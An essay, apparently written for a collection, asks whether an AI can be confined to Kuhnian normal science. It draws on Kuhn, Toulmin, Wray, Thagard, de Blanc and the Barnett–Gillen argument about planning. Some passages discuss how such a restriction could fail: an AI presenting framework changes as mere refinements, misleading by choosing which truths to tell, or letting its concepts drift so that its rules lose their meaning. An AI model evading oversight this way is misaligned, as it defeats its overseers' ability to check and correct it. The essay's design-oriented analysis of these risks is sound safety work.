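# Can AI Be Confined to Normal Science If Scientific Novelty Comes in Degrees?

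## Normal science, framework change and the argument from small steps

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the term "normal science" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for research that solves puzzles within a framework, meaning the concepts, methods, standards of evidence and model solutions that a research community takes for granted. Most scientists spend most of their careers on normal science, but occasionally a field changes its framework. The extreme cases are scientific revolutions.

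Some people hope to make AI safer by having AI systems solve puzzles and leaving changes of framework to people. The objection is that research does not divide so neatly. Small changes of outlook occur during ordinary work and differ only in degree from larger ones, and a long series of them might leave a field, or an AI, with a very different outlook from the one it started with.

### How a science changes, according to Kuhn

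Kuhn's word for a framework was "paradigm". In a 1969 postscript he admitted that he had used it in two senses, for everything a community shares and for the particular solved problems its students learn to imitate. "Framework" covers both. A framework has several layers: explicit laws such as Newton's, commitments to certain instruments and the proper way to use them, and broad assumptions about what exists. After about 1630, for instance, most physical scientists assumed that the universe consists of microscopic particles in motion.

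A scientist can therefore change one layer without changing the others. Any change to part of a framework, however small, is a reframing. Reframing becomes a framework change when it goes so far that the old framework no longer guides the work.

In this vocabulary, a puzzle is a problem that the framework all but guarantees has a solution, and the framework supplies rules about what may count as one. Newton's theory implied that the attraction between two unit masses at unit distance is the same everywhere. Newton never needed the size of that attraction, and about a century passed before Henry Cavendish measured it in the 1790s. Nobody doubted that it had a definite size, so the difficulty lay in building an apparatus that could measure it.

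Newton's successors faced a harder puzzle in the moon's motion. For some sixty years, their calculations gave only about half the observed rate at which the point of the moon's orbit nearest the earth advances. A few of them proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravitation at short distances. Kuhn says this would have changed the framework and set a new puzzle, leaving the old one unsolved. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics, and the law stayed unchanged.

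An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations a framework creates. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, yet some metals gain weight when roasted. For a long time chemists could treat this weight gain as an oddity.

A crisis begins when an anomaly comes to seem like more than just another puzzle. Attempts to resolve it multiply and diverge, and practitioners stop agreeing about what the framework is. Kuhn remarks that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists working on gases. Some crises end because normal science handles the problem after all, and sometimes a field leaves the problem for a later generation. The phlogiston crisis ended in a revolution. Antoine Lavoisier's theory that a burning body takes up oxygen from the air replaced the phlogiston theory, and chemists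 rebuilt much of their science around the new theory.

### Why anyone would confine an AI to puzzles

Puzzles come with known methods and known tests, so people can check an answer without trusting whoever produced it. Carlsmith makes a related point in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which is about research on getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. He argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in fields like philosophy and futurism, where they have to rely on "just thinking about it". His boundary is not quite Kuhn's, since a new theory with sharp experimental predictions may be easy to check and still overturn a framework. He also isn't proposing confinement, since he wants to automate some of the harder work too. The other motive for confinement is to limit goal-directed planning, which means choosing actions by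 their expected effect on an outcome. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 work on AI risk, argues that large-scale novel science requires such planning, and that this makes an AI capable of such science dangerous. An AI that only solved puzzles might need less planning, but the restriction would also exclude valuable work. That work's recurring example of novel science is curing cancer, which Kuhn also used as an example of a pressing problem that is often not a puzzle, because nobody can promise that it has a solution.

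### The heap

The objection to confinement takes its shape from an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. The Greek for heap is *soros*, and philosophers call any argument of this shape a sorites argument. Write H(n) for "n grains make a heap". Then:

- H(10,000) is true.
- For every n above 1, if H(n) is true, then H(n − 1) is true, because taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else.
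- Therefore H(1) is true.

To get from the first line to the last, we apply the second line 9,999 times. Each application looks harmless and the logic is elementary, but the conclusion, that a single grain makes a heap, is absurd. Theories of vagueness are largely competing explanations of what goes wrong in the argument.

The puzzle applies to research if degrees of novelty replace grains. The continuum of novelty is the claim that research runs from routine puzzle-solving to framework change without a natural break. The following case against confinement relies on this claim.

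1. Solving puzzles requires some reframing, if only a slight one.
2. One can arrange possible pieces of research in a series from routine puzzle-solving to framework change, so that each is only slightly more novel than its neighbour.
3. A rule that permits one piece of research has no good ground for forbidding another that is only slightly more novel.
4. Therefore a rule that permits slight reframing has no good ground for forbidding framework change (from 2 and 3).
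5. Suppose that the rule stops somewhere all the same. An AI can still take many permitted steps in a row, each starting from the result of the one before, and together they can amount to a framework change.
6. Therefore a limit on single steps does not keep an AI from framework change (from 5).
7. A rule that forbids even slight reframing forbids the solving of puzzles (from 1).
8. Therefore no limit on the novelty of single steps can confine an AI to normal science and still leave it able to do normal science (from 4, 6 and 7).

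Premises 2 and 5 are easy to confuse because both involve many small differences. Premise 2 is about pieces of research that differ slightly from one another, like piles of sand of every size on a table, and nobody need carry out any of them. In premise 5, an AI carries out the research one step after another. This distinction matters because it is absurd to conclude that one grain makes a heap, but not to predict that someone who keeps removing grains will end up without a heap.

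### Three claims inside the argument

Objectors tend to conflate three claims that the numbered premises help distinguish. The line claim, which underlies premises 2 to 4, is that no line can be drawn between normal science and framework change, or at least only an arbitrary one. The accumulation claim, premise 5, is that permitted steps add up to a forbidden change. The inseparability claim, premise 1, is that puzzle-solving itself requires reframing. Each could be true while the other two are false.

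Take the line claim alone. Suppose that novelty comes in every size, with no gaps. Suppose also that many puzzles call for no reframing whatever, as when an astronomer computes a table of planetary positions from accepted theory, and that small reframings never build on one another because each stays in its own corner or undoes the last. Earth-centred astronomy after Ptolemy came fairly close to that last condition. Astronomers removed its errors by adjusting a system of compounded circles, and an error corrected in one place was likely to show up in another. Centuries of adjustment did not add up to a sun-centred astronomy. (They did add up to a mess, which helped to send Copernicus looking for something else, so the example is not a pure one.)

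The accumulation claim can be true when the other two are false. A speed limit is a sharp line, yet a driver who never exceeds it can still cross a continent. A rule for research could be equally sharp if it forbade any change to a listed set of theories, such as the phlogiston theory in eighteenth-century chemistry. Chemists of that period came to use the balance as a standard tool, learned to retain the gases that reactions give off, and gradually absorbed Newton's theory of gravitation, which led them to treat a gain in weight as a gain in matter. None of these steps would have broken the rule. But according to Kuhn, together they turned the weight gain of roasted metals from an isolated oddity into an outstanding problem for the phlogiston theory. The inseparability claim can be false in this case, since a chemist could have kept solving routine puzzles of analysis without taking any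 of these steps.

The accumulation claim rests on simple arithmetic. If each step moves a framework by at most some small amount *e*, then *k* steps move it by at most *k* times *e*. The total comes near that maximum only if the steps move the framework in roughly the same direction, and whether they do is an empirical question about the research.

Inseparability can also hold on its own. To give a pendulum a definite length, Newton had to treat its bob as a mass concentrated at a point. Suppose every scientific puzzle required some such idealisation, anyone could tell an idealisation from a change to a law, and researchers dropped each idealisation once they had finished the problem. It would then be easy to draw a line, and nothing would accumulate, but a ban on all reframing would still stop research.

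The claims also create problems for different people. If the line claim is true, whoever has to rule on a borderline case has no principled way to decide. The accumulation claim is a problem for an overseer who judges each case separately and finds nothing wrong with any of them. The inseparability claim affects how strict a rule can be before the AI becomes useless.

### Who supplies which part

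The argument combines ideas from writers who were mostly discussing something else. Much of the material for the line claim comes from Kuhn. He places discoveries on a continuum from the shocking to the anticipated, and he denies that a sharp line separates puzzles from counterinstances, which are results that count against a theory. For example, Lavoisier saw a counterinstance where Joseph Priestley, who held to the phlogiston theory, saw a solved puzzle.

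The 1969 postscript adds that a revolution need not be large and may concern a community of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people. X-rays upset the specialists who worked with cathode rays, while astronomers could simply add them to what they knew. Small revolutions support the objector less than they seem to. Kuhn still treats a revolution of any size as a special sort of change, one that reconstructs a group's commitments, so the variation in size does not show that revolutions differ only in degree from puzzle-solving.

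Others, notably the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, have doubted the distinction itself. In *Does the Distinction between Normal and Revolutionary Science Hold Water?* (1970), Toulmin credited Kuhn with making people face how deep some conceptual changes had gone, then looked for a way beyond the theory of revolutions.

Kuhn's description of normal science gives the inseparability claim some support. Charles Coulomb needed electrical theory to design the apparatus with which he measured the force between charges, and his measurements then refined the theory. Kuhn holds that most normal research in many sciences is of this kind, and he counts it as making a framework more precise. If any change to a framework, however small, is a reframing, then much of this refinement qualifies. But this does not show that every puzzle requires reframing.

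Kuhn writes that the passage from one framework to the next is "far from a cumulative process", and he compares it, with reservations, to the moment when a drawing of a bird suddenly looks like an antelope. Historians who stress continuity support the opposite view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) describes several, from Pierre Duhem to Peter Dear, who find it hard to locate any sharp break between medieval and Renaissance practice and the new science. In their view, the supposed revolutionaries all still worked partly within the old traditions. The same entry quotes Toulmin and June Goodfield, who wrote in 1961, in connection with Copernicus, that thoroughgoing revolutions in science "are just about out of the question".

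If that is right, great changes consist of smaller ones, as the accumulation claim requires. But the evidence comes from many scholars working over generations with no rule about novelty, so it does not show that a single researcher limited to small steps would produce changes as great.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* concedes that the difficulty of tasks "falls on a spectrum", which is the same continuum described in terms of the work an AI would do. It also argues that an AI doing novel science has to learn new facts and skills along the way, so its capabilities change as it works, and these changes accumulate. The argument concerns projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Applying it to an AI that solves modest puzzles requires the further assumption that modest puzzles also teach the AI enough to matter. Premise 3 comes from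 the paradox of the heap.

### The field's framework and the AI's

A restriction may be meant to protect the field's framework or the AI's working framework, meaning the concepts, methods and standards the AI reasons with. The two frameworks may differ.

Among human scientists, an individual's framework and the field's can change separately. In 1772 Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy, recording his conviction that burning bodies absorb some part of the atmosphere. By then he also believed that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory, so his own framework had begun to change while chemistry's had not. Priestley had collected oxygen before Lavoisier understood it, but he never accepted Lavoisier's explanation of it and kept his old framework after the field's had changed.

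An AI could be in either situation. It might use only orthodox methods, report a measurement that nobody expected, and leave people to rebuild their framework around the result. Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays this way, when a screen glowed during a normal investigation of cathode rays. Or the AI might start sorting its data by concepts of its own, or accepting weaker evidence than the field does, while its answers still look like routine solutions.

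The difference matters to a designer because a field's framework and an AI's working framework change in different ways. Kuhn argues that there is no higher standard for choosing between frameworks than the assent of the relevant community. A field's framework therefore changes publicly, and only as fast as its members are persuaded. An AI's working framework can change without any community's assent, and there may be no published record of the change. So the three claims need to be tested separately for each framework, and the results may differ. Small steps might well accumulate slowly in a field, where other people have to adopt each one, and much faster in an AI that starts each day from its own notes from the day before.

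## Decide what harm the restriction is meant to prevent

After deciding whose framework to protect, a designer still has to say what would go wrong if it changed. Novelty is not harmful in itself, so a cut-off on novelty helps only if some harm increases with it. There are at least four candidates. The AI might become a goal-directed planner. Its concepts might change so much that goals or rules stated in the old ones lose their meaning. People might become unable to check its work. Or its results might be dangerous in themselves, whoever produced them.

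It also matters who finds the work novel, because the four harms do not all depend on novelty to the same party. A technique can be well known in the field but new to the AI, or familiar to the AI but baffling to the people who supervise it.

### Goal-directed planning

Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen's argument in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, that large projects in novel science require planning, goes roughly like this:

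1. People can say what success in such a project would be, but not which actions lead to it. A recipe tells a cook how to bake a cake, and nobody has the recipe for a cancer cure.
2. The obstacles along the way are new and of many kinds. Someone building a fusion rocket may have to test the steel, find it poor, and renegotiate with the supplier or look for another.
3. Nobody can prepare a strategy for every obstacle in advance. There are too many of them, and a prepared stock of strategies fails when a wholly new class of obstacle turns up.
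4. An AI that keeps the outcome in view, and works out a strategy when it meets an obstacle, avoids both problems.
5. So if an AI reliably succeeds at such projects, we can predict its behaviour fairly well by assuming that it picks actions for their effect on the outcome.

Their name for such an AI is "approximately consequentialist", and they give a simple condition for a consequentialist goal:

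I(a ; g | s) ≤ ε

Here *a* stands for the AI's early actions, *s* for a short run of later states of the world, and *g* for whether the AI achieved its goal. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much an observer can learn about one thing from another. The condition is that once the observer knows the later states, learning the early actions adds at most a small amount of information, ε, about whether the AI achieved its goal. With constraints on conduct, such as "always follow this procedure", the observer instead needs to know the early actions, and the later states add almost nothing.

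A rule that confines an AI to normal science constrains its conduct, and Barnett and Gillen warn that constraints that are easy to state are often easy to get around. An AI forbidden to state falsehoods can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Similarly, an AI forbidden to change a framework might present its changes as refinements. The rule is therefore weakest against an AI that already plans well, because such an AI is good at getting past obstacles like this one.

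The argument doesn't establish a point at which planning begins. Barnett and Gillen treat goal-directedness, like task difficulty, as a matter of degree. They accept that an AI can write relatively simple code and be safe. But they think such an AI lacks skills such as designing novel experiments, which normal science constantly requires. Cavendish, for example, had to design one.

Barnett and Gillen's own examples suggest that a project can require a lot of planning without much reframing, and the reverse. The projects they count as large enough include the development of quantum mechanics, which changed the framework of physics, and the Apollo Program, which took people to the moon using mostly Newton's framework. Apollo's engineers met a huge variety of new obstacles. If that variety is what makes planning necessary, Apollo needed a great deal of planning but hardly any reframing. Barnett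 and Gillen also sketch a rough scale of novelty that runs from copying training data, through new Go strategies, to inventing special relativity from scratch, which Einstein did without running a large engineering project. In their argument, "novel" means new relative to what the AI learned in training, so a puzzle that the field regards as routine may count as novel for the AI. A designer worried about planning might do better to limit the length and variety of projects.

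*The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (tsvibt, 2023), a set of notes on what happens to a mind as it acquires ideas far beyond its starting point, links novelty to planning more directly. It suggests that "agency comes along with novelty", where an agent is roughly a mind that pushes the world in some direction. tsvibt's reasoning is that a mind has to investigate unfamiliar things by itself to learn a lot that is new, and that there may be no way to separate this from agency. Because the suggestion is about minds that go far beyond their starting point, it gives little reason to fear any one small reframing.

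In a written exchange in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky, who disagree about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, discussed how far AI could go in science before it became dangerous. Ngo argued that because evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science, it should be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's scientific ability than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will "systematically overestimate" how much scientific ability they can get without the other. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars. Its makers can ask it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't make it very good at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones. In his view, people prove theorems with the same reasoning they apply to hand axes and to other people.

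If Yudkowsky is right, a designer who sets a cut-off by intuition will tend to set it too high, though his claim doesn't specify by how much. When Ngo suggested discussing what the two abilities have in common, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone. He also left room for some safe work, since he did not rule out that a shallow system, relying on memorised patterns and a very deep search, could prove a theorem only mildly out of human reach.

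The idea of pushing science too far also depends on the assumption that greater scientific ability eventually brings greater ability at everything else, and it is unclear whether it does. Human mathematicians had to reuse abilities that evolved for other purposes, because evolution never selected anyone for proving theorems. They would have had to do this even if a theorem-prover could be built in quite different ways, so the human case is weak evidence about what an AI has to be like. Ngo had in mind an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understands nothing else.

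Chess is the usual precedent for an AI whose goals are confined to one domain. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written later the same month, Ngo starts from the observation that AIs have met several "grand challenges" with far less generality than people expected them to need. A chess program makes plans only about the board, and an AI searching for a proof could likewise have a goal that lies wholly inside mathematics. Yudkowsky objected to this kind of separation on the grounds that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call the problem. But that is also true of chess programs, and an output can have effects that the program never took into account. The comparison seems fair for theorem-proving, though I would not rely on it for research that involves ordering steel. For theorem-proving, it favours limiting what the AI can act on rather than how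 novel its work is, since a proof that uses wholly new mathematics need not be more dangerous than one that uses old mathematics.

### Goals and rules stated in old concepts

An AI might have a goal that people are happy with, and then learn that the world does not contain the things the goal is about. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the AI's model of what exists, which is one layer of its working framework. In his example, an AI that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the AI moves to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it is no longer obvious which states of the world meet the goal.

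He worked out a much smaller case in full. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which is worth 1, while every other place is worth 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places, but its goal assigns values to only four.

De Blanc's answer is to translate each place in the new model into places in the old one, and let the new place inherit their value. The translation can be a matter of probability. His program found this one, where each column shows how a new place divides among the old ones:

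| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To value a new place, the agent multiplies each number in that place's column by the value of the old place in the same row, then adds up the results. The new right end gets 1 and everything else gets 0, which is what most people would have wanted.

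But this goal was an easy one, because the corridor still has a right end when it turns out to be longer. A harder case, which de Blanc does not discuss, is the goal of standing in the second place from the left. By the same table, the second place in the new corridor is worth 1 and the middle place is worth about 0.5, although nobody decided that the middle place was half as good. In both cases the model gains one place, and whether that disturbs the goal depends on which place the goal mentions.

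The program finds the translation by searching for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other. It looks for the pair with the smallest total mismatch between the two models' predictions about the effects of each action and about what the agent will see. The search started from random values and settled on several different answers, and the table gives the best result from ten runs. de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

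His set-up also differs from the way companies now build AI. In his paper, programmers write down a value for every state of a model they understand. Barnett and Gillen describe the current method as training on external behaviour, which they consider an extremely imprecise way to specify goals. An AI trained this way may have no list of values to translate. But people still give it rules in words, and words depend on concepts too. Suppose a laboratory forbids its AI to order poisons, and the AI gradually stops classifying substances as poisonous or not and thinks only in terms of dose and route of exposure. A toxicologist would see nothing novel in this. Yet it would no longer be clear which orders the rule forbids, since almost anything is poisonous in some dose.

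A concept can come to work differently even if it stays the same. tsvibt compares this to a piece of computer code that behaves differently after someone changes a function it calls, though the piece itself is unchanged. An inspector could find a rule intact, word for word, in an AI that no longer applies it as before.

A change in an AI's model of the world need not have bad consequences. *Ontological crisis*, an explanatory page on the forum LessWrong, gives as the worst case an AI that keeps using its old goals after its model has changed and so threatens humanity. At the other extreme, it says, the AI loses all ability to understand the world and is no threat to anyone.

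For this harm, the size of a reframing is a poor guide. A slight change in an AI's concept of a poison might make the rules in its laboratory less clear, even if a large change in its theory of galaxies did not. It makes more sense to list the concepts that the AI's goals and rules rely on, and to retest those goals and rules whenever one of the concepts changes. Another option is to state rules in terms whose meaning doesn't depend on the AI's theories. De Blanc considers a similar approach for goals, defining them by the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. He finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world rather than the inputs, and the agent might learn to manipulate the inputs. The difficulty is less serious for a simple prohibition. A rule about which machines the AI may send commands to does not depend on what the AI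 believes about atoms, though somebody has to enforce it from outside.

### Work that people cannot check

Puzzles were attractive partly because people can check the answers, and unfamiliar ideas make checking harder. tsvibt imagines an outsider listening to set theorists, the mathematicians who study infinite sets, as they discuss "HOD mice" and the "proper forcing axiom". The outsider can tell that they are reasoning about something, but not whether the reasoning is valid. If the set theorists developed a powerful new way of thinking that also worked outside mathematics, the outsider would not notice.

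People do not always have to understand something to keep it safe, though. Nobody could follow a perfect chess program's search, but tsvibt points out that the program would predictably win any winnable position and do nothing else, at least if its opponent isn't trying to bring about some other effect. A search for an answer that is unique and easy to verify has the same advantage, provided the program has no faults, because an observer can ignore how it found the answer. A proof that a computer can check line by line may be safe to accept however strange its ideas are. A routine analysis of a million medical records with a mistake in the data cleaning may be much harder to check.

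Unfamiliar knowledge can also be safe because it hardly matters, as when an AI can predict which street lamps will fail first. Sometimes people can isolate it from the rest of what the AI does, provided the AI does not rebuild it elsewhere. They can also sometimes learn it themselves, so a cut-off based on what people can check should move as they learn.

Science is harder to oversee than chess because nobody can say in advance where research will lead. A chess program only plays chess, but Roentgen's study of cathode rays led to an image of the bones in his wife's hand. Pieces of knowledge that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, even if no reframing occurs. Someone who has mastered a set of harmless techniques may be able to combine them to build a weapon, yet a reviewer who assesses each technique separately will correctly approve them all.

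Over a long run of research, the difficulty probably does rise with novelty, perhaps faster than the number of new ideas. According to tsvibt, each new idea changes the setting in which the older ideas work, so an observer who doesn't understand the new idea also loses some understanding of the older ones. But what matters here is how far the AI's work goes beyond what the checkers know. An AI could stay strictly within the framework of a specialised field and still be far beyond anyone available to supervise it.

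### Results that are dangerous in themselves

Some results are dangerous even if people understand them perfectly and the AI that produced them has no plans of its own. The discovery of nuclear fission was both novel and dangerous, but a result can be one without the other. Finding a cheaper way to make a known nerve agent might be an ordinary puzzle in chemistry. A new account of how galaxies form could overturn cosmology without endangering anybody.

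In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said that the danger of solving an intellectual problem depends on its subject matter. He worried about subjects in which a solution puts dangerous strategies within easy reach. He thought using a superintelligence to engineer nanosystems, machines built at the scale of molecules, would be lethally dangerous, but less dangerous than having it write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. Nanosystems might well require the most novel engineering of the three. He also expected that the first workable way to make such an AI safe, if anyone found one, would consist mostly of keeping it from thinking about dangerous topics that it did not absolutely need. Such a restriction rules out a list of subjects, and an AI could still do very original work outside them.

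Novelty is somewhat relevant to this harm, because a list can include only dangers that somebody has thought of. It can include the known nerve agents but not one from a class no chemist has imagined. I think this is a good reason to have people review surprising results before anyone publishes them. It is a weaker reason to forbid the research, since most surprising results are not weapons.

### Three curves of risk against novelty

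The risk of harm from a piece of research could rise steadily with its novelty, jump at some point, or be unrelated to novelty. All three are compatible with novelty coming in degrees, and what a cut-off can achieve depends on which is true.

If risk rises steadily with novelty, a cut-off works tolerably well and its exact position is not critical. If risk increases by at most *m* for each unit of novelty, setting the cut-off *d* units too high raises the worst permitted risk by at most *m* times *d*. The objector is right that two neighbouring pieces of research hardly differ, so it matters little which side of the line either of them falls on. The designer has to decide how much risk the extra research is worth, as people do with speed limits. The difficulty of checking an AI's work over a long project may rise steadily too, although it could rise faster towards the end.

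Risk can jump suddenly even if novelty increases smoothly, just as water warms by degrees but boils at a definite temperature. If there is such a jump, two neighbouring pieces of research on either side of it should be treated differently because one is much more dangerous, so premise 3 of the argument from small steps fails at that point. But nobody knows where the jump is, and a cut-off just above it would let through some of the research it was meant to stop, so the designer has to leave a wide margin and give up useful work. Planning might cause such a jump. tsvibt suggests that even if a mind can gain a lot of understanding with little agency, a small amount of strategic thinking could turn it into something that tries to reshape the world. If so, testing the AI directly for planning would be more useful than measuring the novelty of its research. Changes in an AI's concepts may produce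 several jumps, one wherever a reframing affects something that an important rule depends on, and these could come very early on the novelty scale.

If risk has no relation to novelty, a novelty cut-off reduces harm only by reducing the amount of research. Blocking the most novel 30 per cent of equally risky projects would remove about 30 per cent of the expected harm, but so would blocking 30 per cent at random, which would spare some of the most original work. Apart from dangers that nobody has yet thought to list, dangerous results probably come closest to this case, so the designer should restrict subjects to prevent them.

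## Grade how far a piece of research departs from its framework

Anyone who limits novelty needs a way to tell how novel a piece of research is. Premise 2 of the argument from small steps assumes that research can be arranged in a finely graded series, and the most direct way to test this is to try to build the scale. Several people have built one, mostly for other purposes. Before relying on any of these scales, a designer needs to know whether it measures one quantity or several, whether anyone can apply it before the research is finished, and whose framework it measures departures from.

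### Toulmin's objection and Kuhn's pairs

*Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) contains Toulmin's doubts about normal and revolutionary science, together with Kuhn's reply. Toulmin argued from the history of geology, in which Georges Cuvier had explained sharp breaks in the layers of rock by catastrophes that he thought too sudden and violent to have natural causes. Louis Agassiz developed the theory, but to fit the evidence he had to keep adding catastrophes and making each one smaller. Eventually there were so many small ones that they showed regularities, and geologists could look for their causes as they did with anything else. By then, Cuvier's distinction between a catastrophe and an ordinary event had disappeared.

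Toulmin thought that Kuhn was moving in the same direction. In his reading, Kuhn had first identified revolutions by a complete failure of understanding between the two sides. Yet many physicists worked from 1890 to 1930, and many of them could explain why they moved from Newton's physics to Einstein's. If a milder misunderstanding is enough, revolutions become very common, and perhaps every generation of scientists with its own ideas goes through a few. Revolutions are then the ordinary units of scientific change and differ from one another only in degree. Toulmin asked Kuhn how large the mismatch between two generations had to be to count as a revolution.

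Kuhn replied that he had been writing about small revolutions from the start, and that Toulmin had left out half of the history of geology. Geologists had also argued over whether sudden, destructive events did much to shape the earth, and those who believed in slow, uniform change lost that argument. An earthquake and the erosion of a riverbank both have natural causes, but they are different kinds of process.

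This is a fair answer, though it proves less than Kuhn needed. Two processes can differ in kind at the extremes and still have cases between them that are hard to classify, such as a flood that strips a hillside in an afternoon. Kuhn came close to conceding this. People often asked him whether a development was normal or revolutionary, and he usually had to say that he did not know. He thought it was enough for the distinction to work in far more cases than he had supplied so far.

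His best evidence is a set of matched pairs. Ohm's law, I = V/R, gives the current in a wire from the voltage and the resistance. The Joule–Lenz law, H = RI², gives the heat produced in the wire from the resistance and the current. Kuhn counts Ohm's law as revolutionary and the Joule–Lenz law as normal science, although both are short formulas about wires and look equally novel on paper. Kuhn's 1969 postscript explains why. When the Joule–Lenz law appeared, researchers already knew what they meant by heat, current and resistance, and they learned something new about those quantities from it. Ohm's law required them to redefine "current" and "resistance". Many researchers resisted it because it could not have been right under the old definitions.

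Discoveries of new substances can be paired in the same way. The discovery of oxygen came with a new theory of burning and acidity. When chemists found neon, they already had the idea of an inert gas and a column of the periodic table to put it in, both from helium.

These pairs suggest that a reviewer could ask of any result whether it adds information about things the field already recognises or requires people to change what their words mean. This is a different question from how big the result is. Kuhn suspected that every revolution discards some generalisation that had worked partly as a definition. He also held that many laws are part law and part definition, in proportions that shift over time, so the question will not always have a clear answer.

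Counting revolutions would be a poor way to measure how far a field has moved, because a later revolution can partly reverse an earlier one. According to Kuhn, André-Marie Ampère's theory of the circuit was revolutionary, at least for French electricians, because it separated the effects of electric currents from those of static electricity. Ohm's law was then revolutionary because it brought some of the separated concepts back together.

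Kuhn insisted that we cannot call research normal or revolutionary without first saying for which community. These communities typically have about a hundred members, so a subject name such as "chemistry" is too broad to identify one. Kuhn proposed to find them by looking at who attends specialised conferences, who sends drafts to whom, and who cites whom. A designer would have to use the same evidence, because a grade of novelty has no meaning until somebody has named the community.

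### Wray's test

The philosopher Ernan McMullin pressed Toulmin's point further in 1993. He sorted Kuhn's revolutions into shallow, intermediate and deep ones, with X-rays at the shallow end, and placed them on one spectrum with the solving of puzzles. Wray (2006), in *Kuhnian revolutions revisited*, defends Kuhn against him. Wray argues that a principled distinction survives if one looks at what happens to a research community. A revolution occurs when three conditions hold together:

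- The community replaces its taxonomy, meaning its scheme for sorting things into kinds, with an incompatible one.
- There is widespread disappointment with existing practices.
- The two sides do not share standards that could settle the dispute.

In Wray's view, Copernican astronomy meets all three. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy used "planet" for a wandering star, which excluded the earth. Copernicans used it for a body that orbits the sun, which included the earth and meant the moon needed a new category. Both sides wanted accurate predictions, but tables based on either theory could misplace Mars by about five degrees, so accuracy did not settle the matter. Copernicans could explain why Mercury and Venus never stray far from the sun. Ptolemy's followers could point out that nobody had detected the small shifts in the stars' positions that a moving earth should produce. The two sides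 had no agreed way to weigh these advantages against each other.

Wray accepts that the test removes the discoveries of X-rays and the planet Uranus from Kuhn's list of revolutions, because scientists could add both to their existing taxonomies without rearranging anything. He also agrees with the philosopher Alexander Bird that some important discoveries are neither normal nor revolutionary. The discovery of DNA's structure, for instance, seems to have given a new field its first framework rather than replacing an old one. If so, it doesn't fall anywhere on a scale from puzzle-solving to revolution.

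Wray's distinction is principled but not sharp. Disappointment can be more or less widespread, and a community may agree on nearly all of its standards but disagree about one. Wray himself says only that the Copernican dispute was resolved "to a large extent" without shared standards. So he gives good reason to think that revolutions differ from puzzle-solving in more than size, but he doesn't rule out a series of intermediate cases.

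The test has two larger problems as a tool for restricting AI. First, Wray counts only successful revolutions, so nobody can identify one until the community has changed. The mood of astronomers in 1543 would not have helped a reviewer of Copernicus's book much either, since much of the disappointment with Ptolemy developed later, as people noticed what the new theory could explain. Second, only communities can have revolutions. Tycho Brahe abandoned Ptolemy's system for one of his own, and Wray does not count this as a revolution in astronomy. By the same reasoning, an AI could replace its entire working framework without violating a rule against revolutions in this sense.

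The condition about standards is more useful because a reviewer can apply it to a proposal. Suppose an AI proposes to test whether a new alloy resists corrosion. Metallurgists already agree on what would count as an answer. They may not agree if the AI proposes to replace their definition of corrosion, and the reviewer can find this out by asking them before the work starts.

Even so, what the AI submits for review may be misleading. In a comment that Lakatos and Musgrave include, the historian L. Pearce Williams gives Michael Faraday's electrical research of the 1830s as an example. In the published papers, each experiment follows clearly from the last, and Williams says there could be no better illustration of normal science. But Faraday's diary, letters and manuscript notes show that he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821. Someone who graded his research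 from the papers alone would have wrongly called him a puzzle-solver.

### Thagard's ranking of conceptual changes

Paul Thagard's *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992) provides something closer to a ruler. He describes a science's concepts as a network. Links in the network record that one thing is a kind of another, that one is a part of another, that a general rule connects two concepts, or that an individual object is an instance of a concept. Changes to the network can then be ranked from mild to radical. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, set out the ranking with examples, most of them about whales and Darwin:

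| Rank | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new instance | That distant blob is a whale |
| 2 | A new rule | Whales eat sardines |
| 3 | A new part | Whales have spleens |
| 4 | A new link between kinds | Dolphins are a kind of whale |
| 5 | A new concept | "Sound wave" |
| 6 | The loss of a distinction | Darwin gives up a division between species and varieties |
| 7 | A reorganised hierarchy | Darwin moves humans in among the animals |
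| 8 | A new principle of classification | Darwin classifies by descent instead of by form |

(Thagard has nine ranks, because he separates weak rules from strong ones.)

The ranking depends on the type of change, not the amount. A minor addition like the whale's spleen outranks every new rule, even one that upsets a whole field. There is also no way to compare one new concept with a hundred new rules. Thagard seems to have known that the order was loose, since Systems Common Web's *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)*, a page from an online collection of quotations, quotes him calling the changes only "roughly ordered" by severity. Ohm's law is also hard to rank. It looks like a new rule when written down, so it would get rank 2, and only someone who knew what "current" used to mean would see that it belonged higher.

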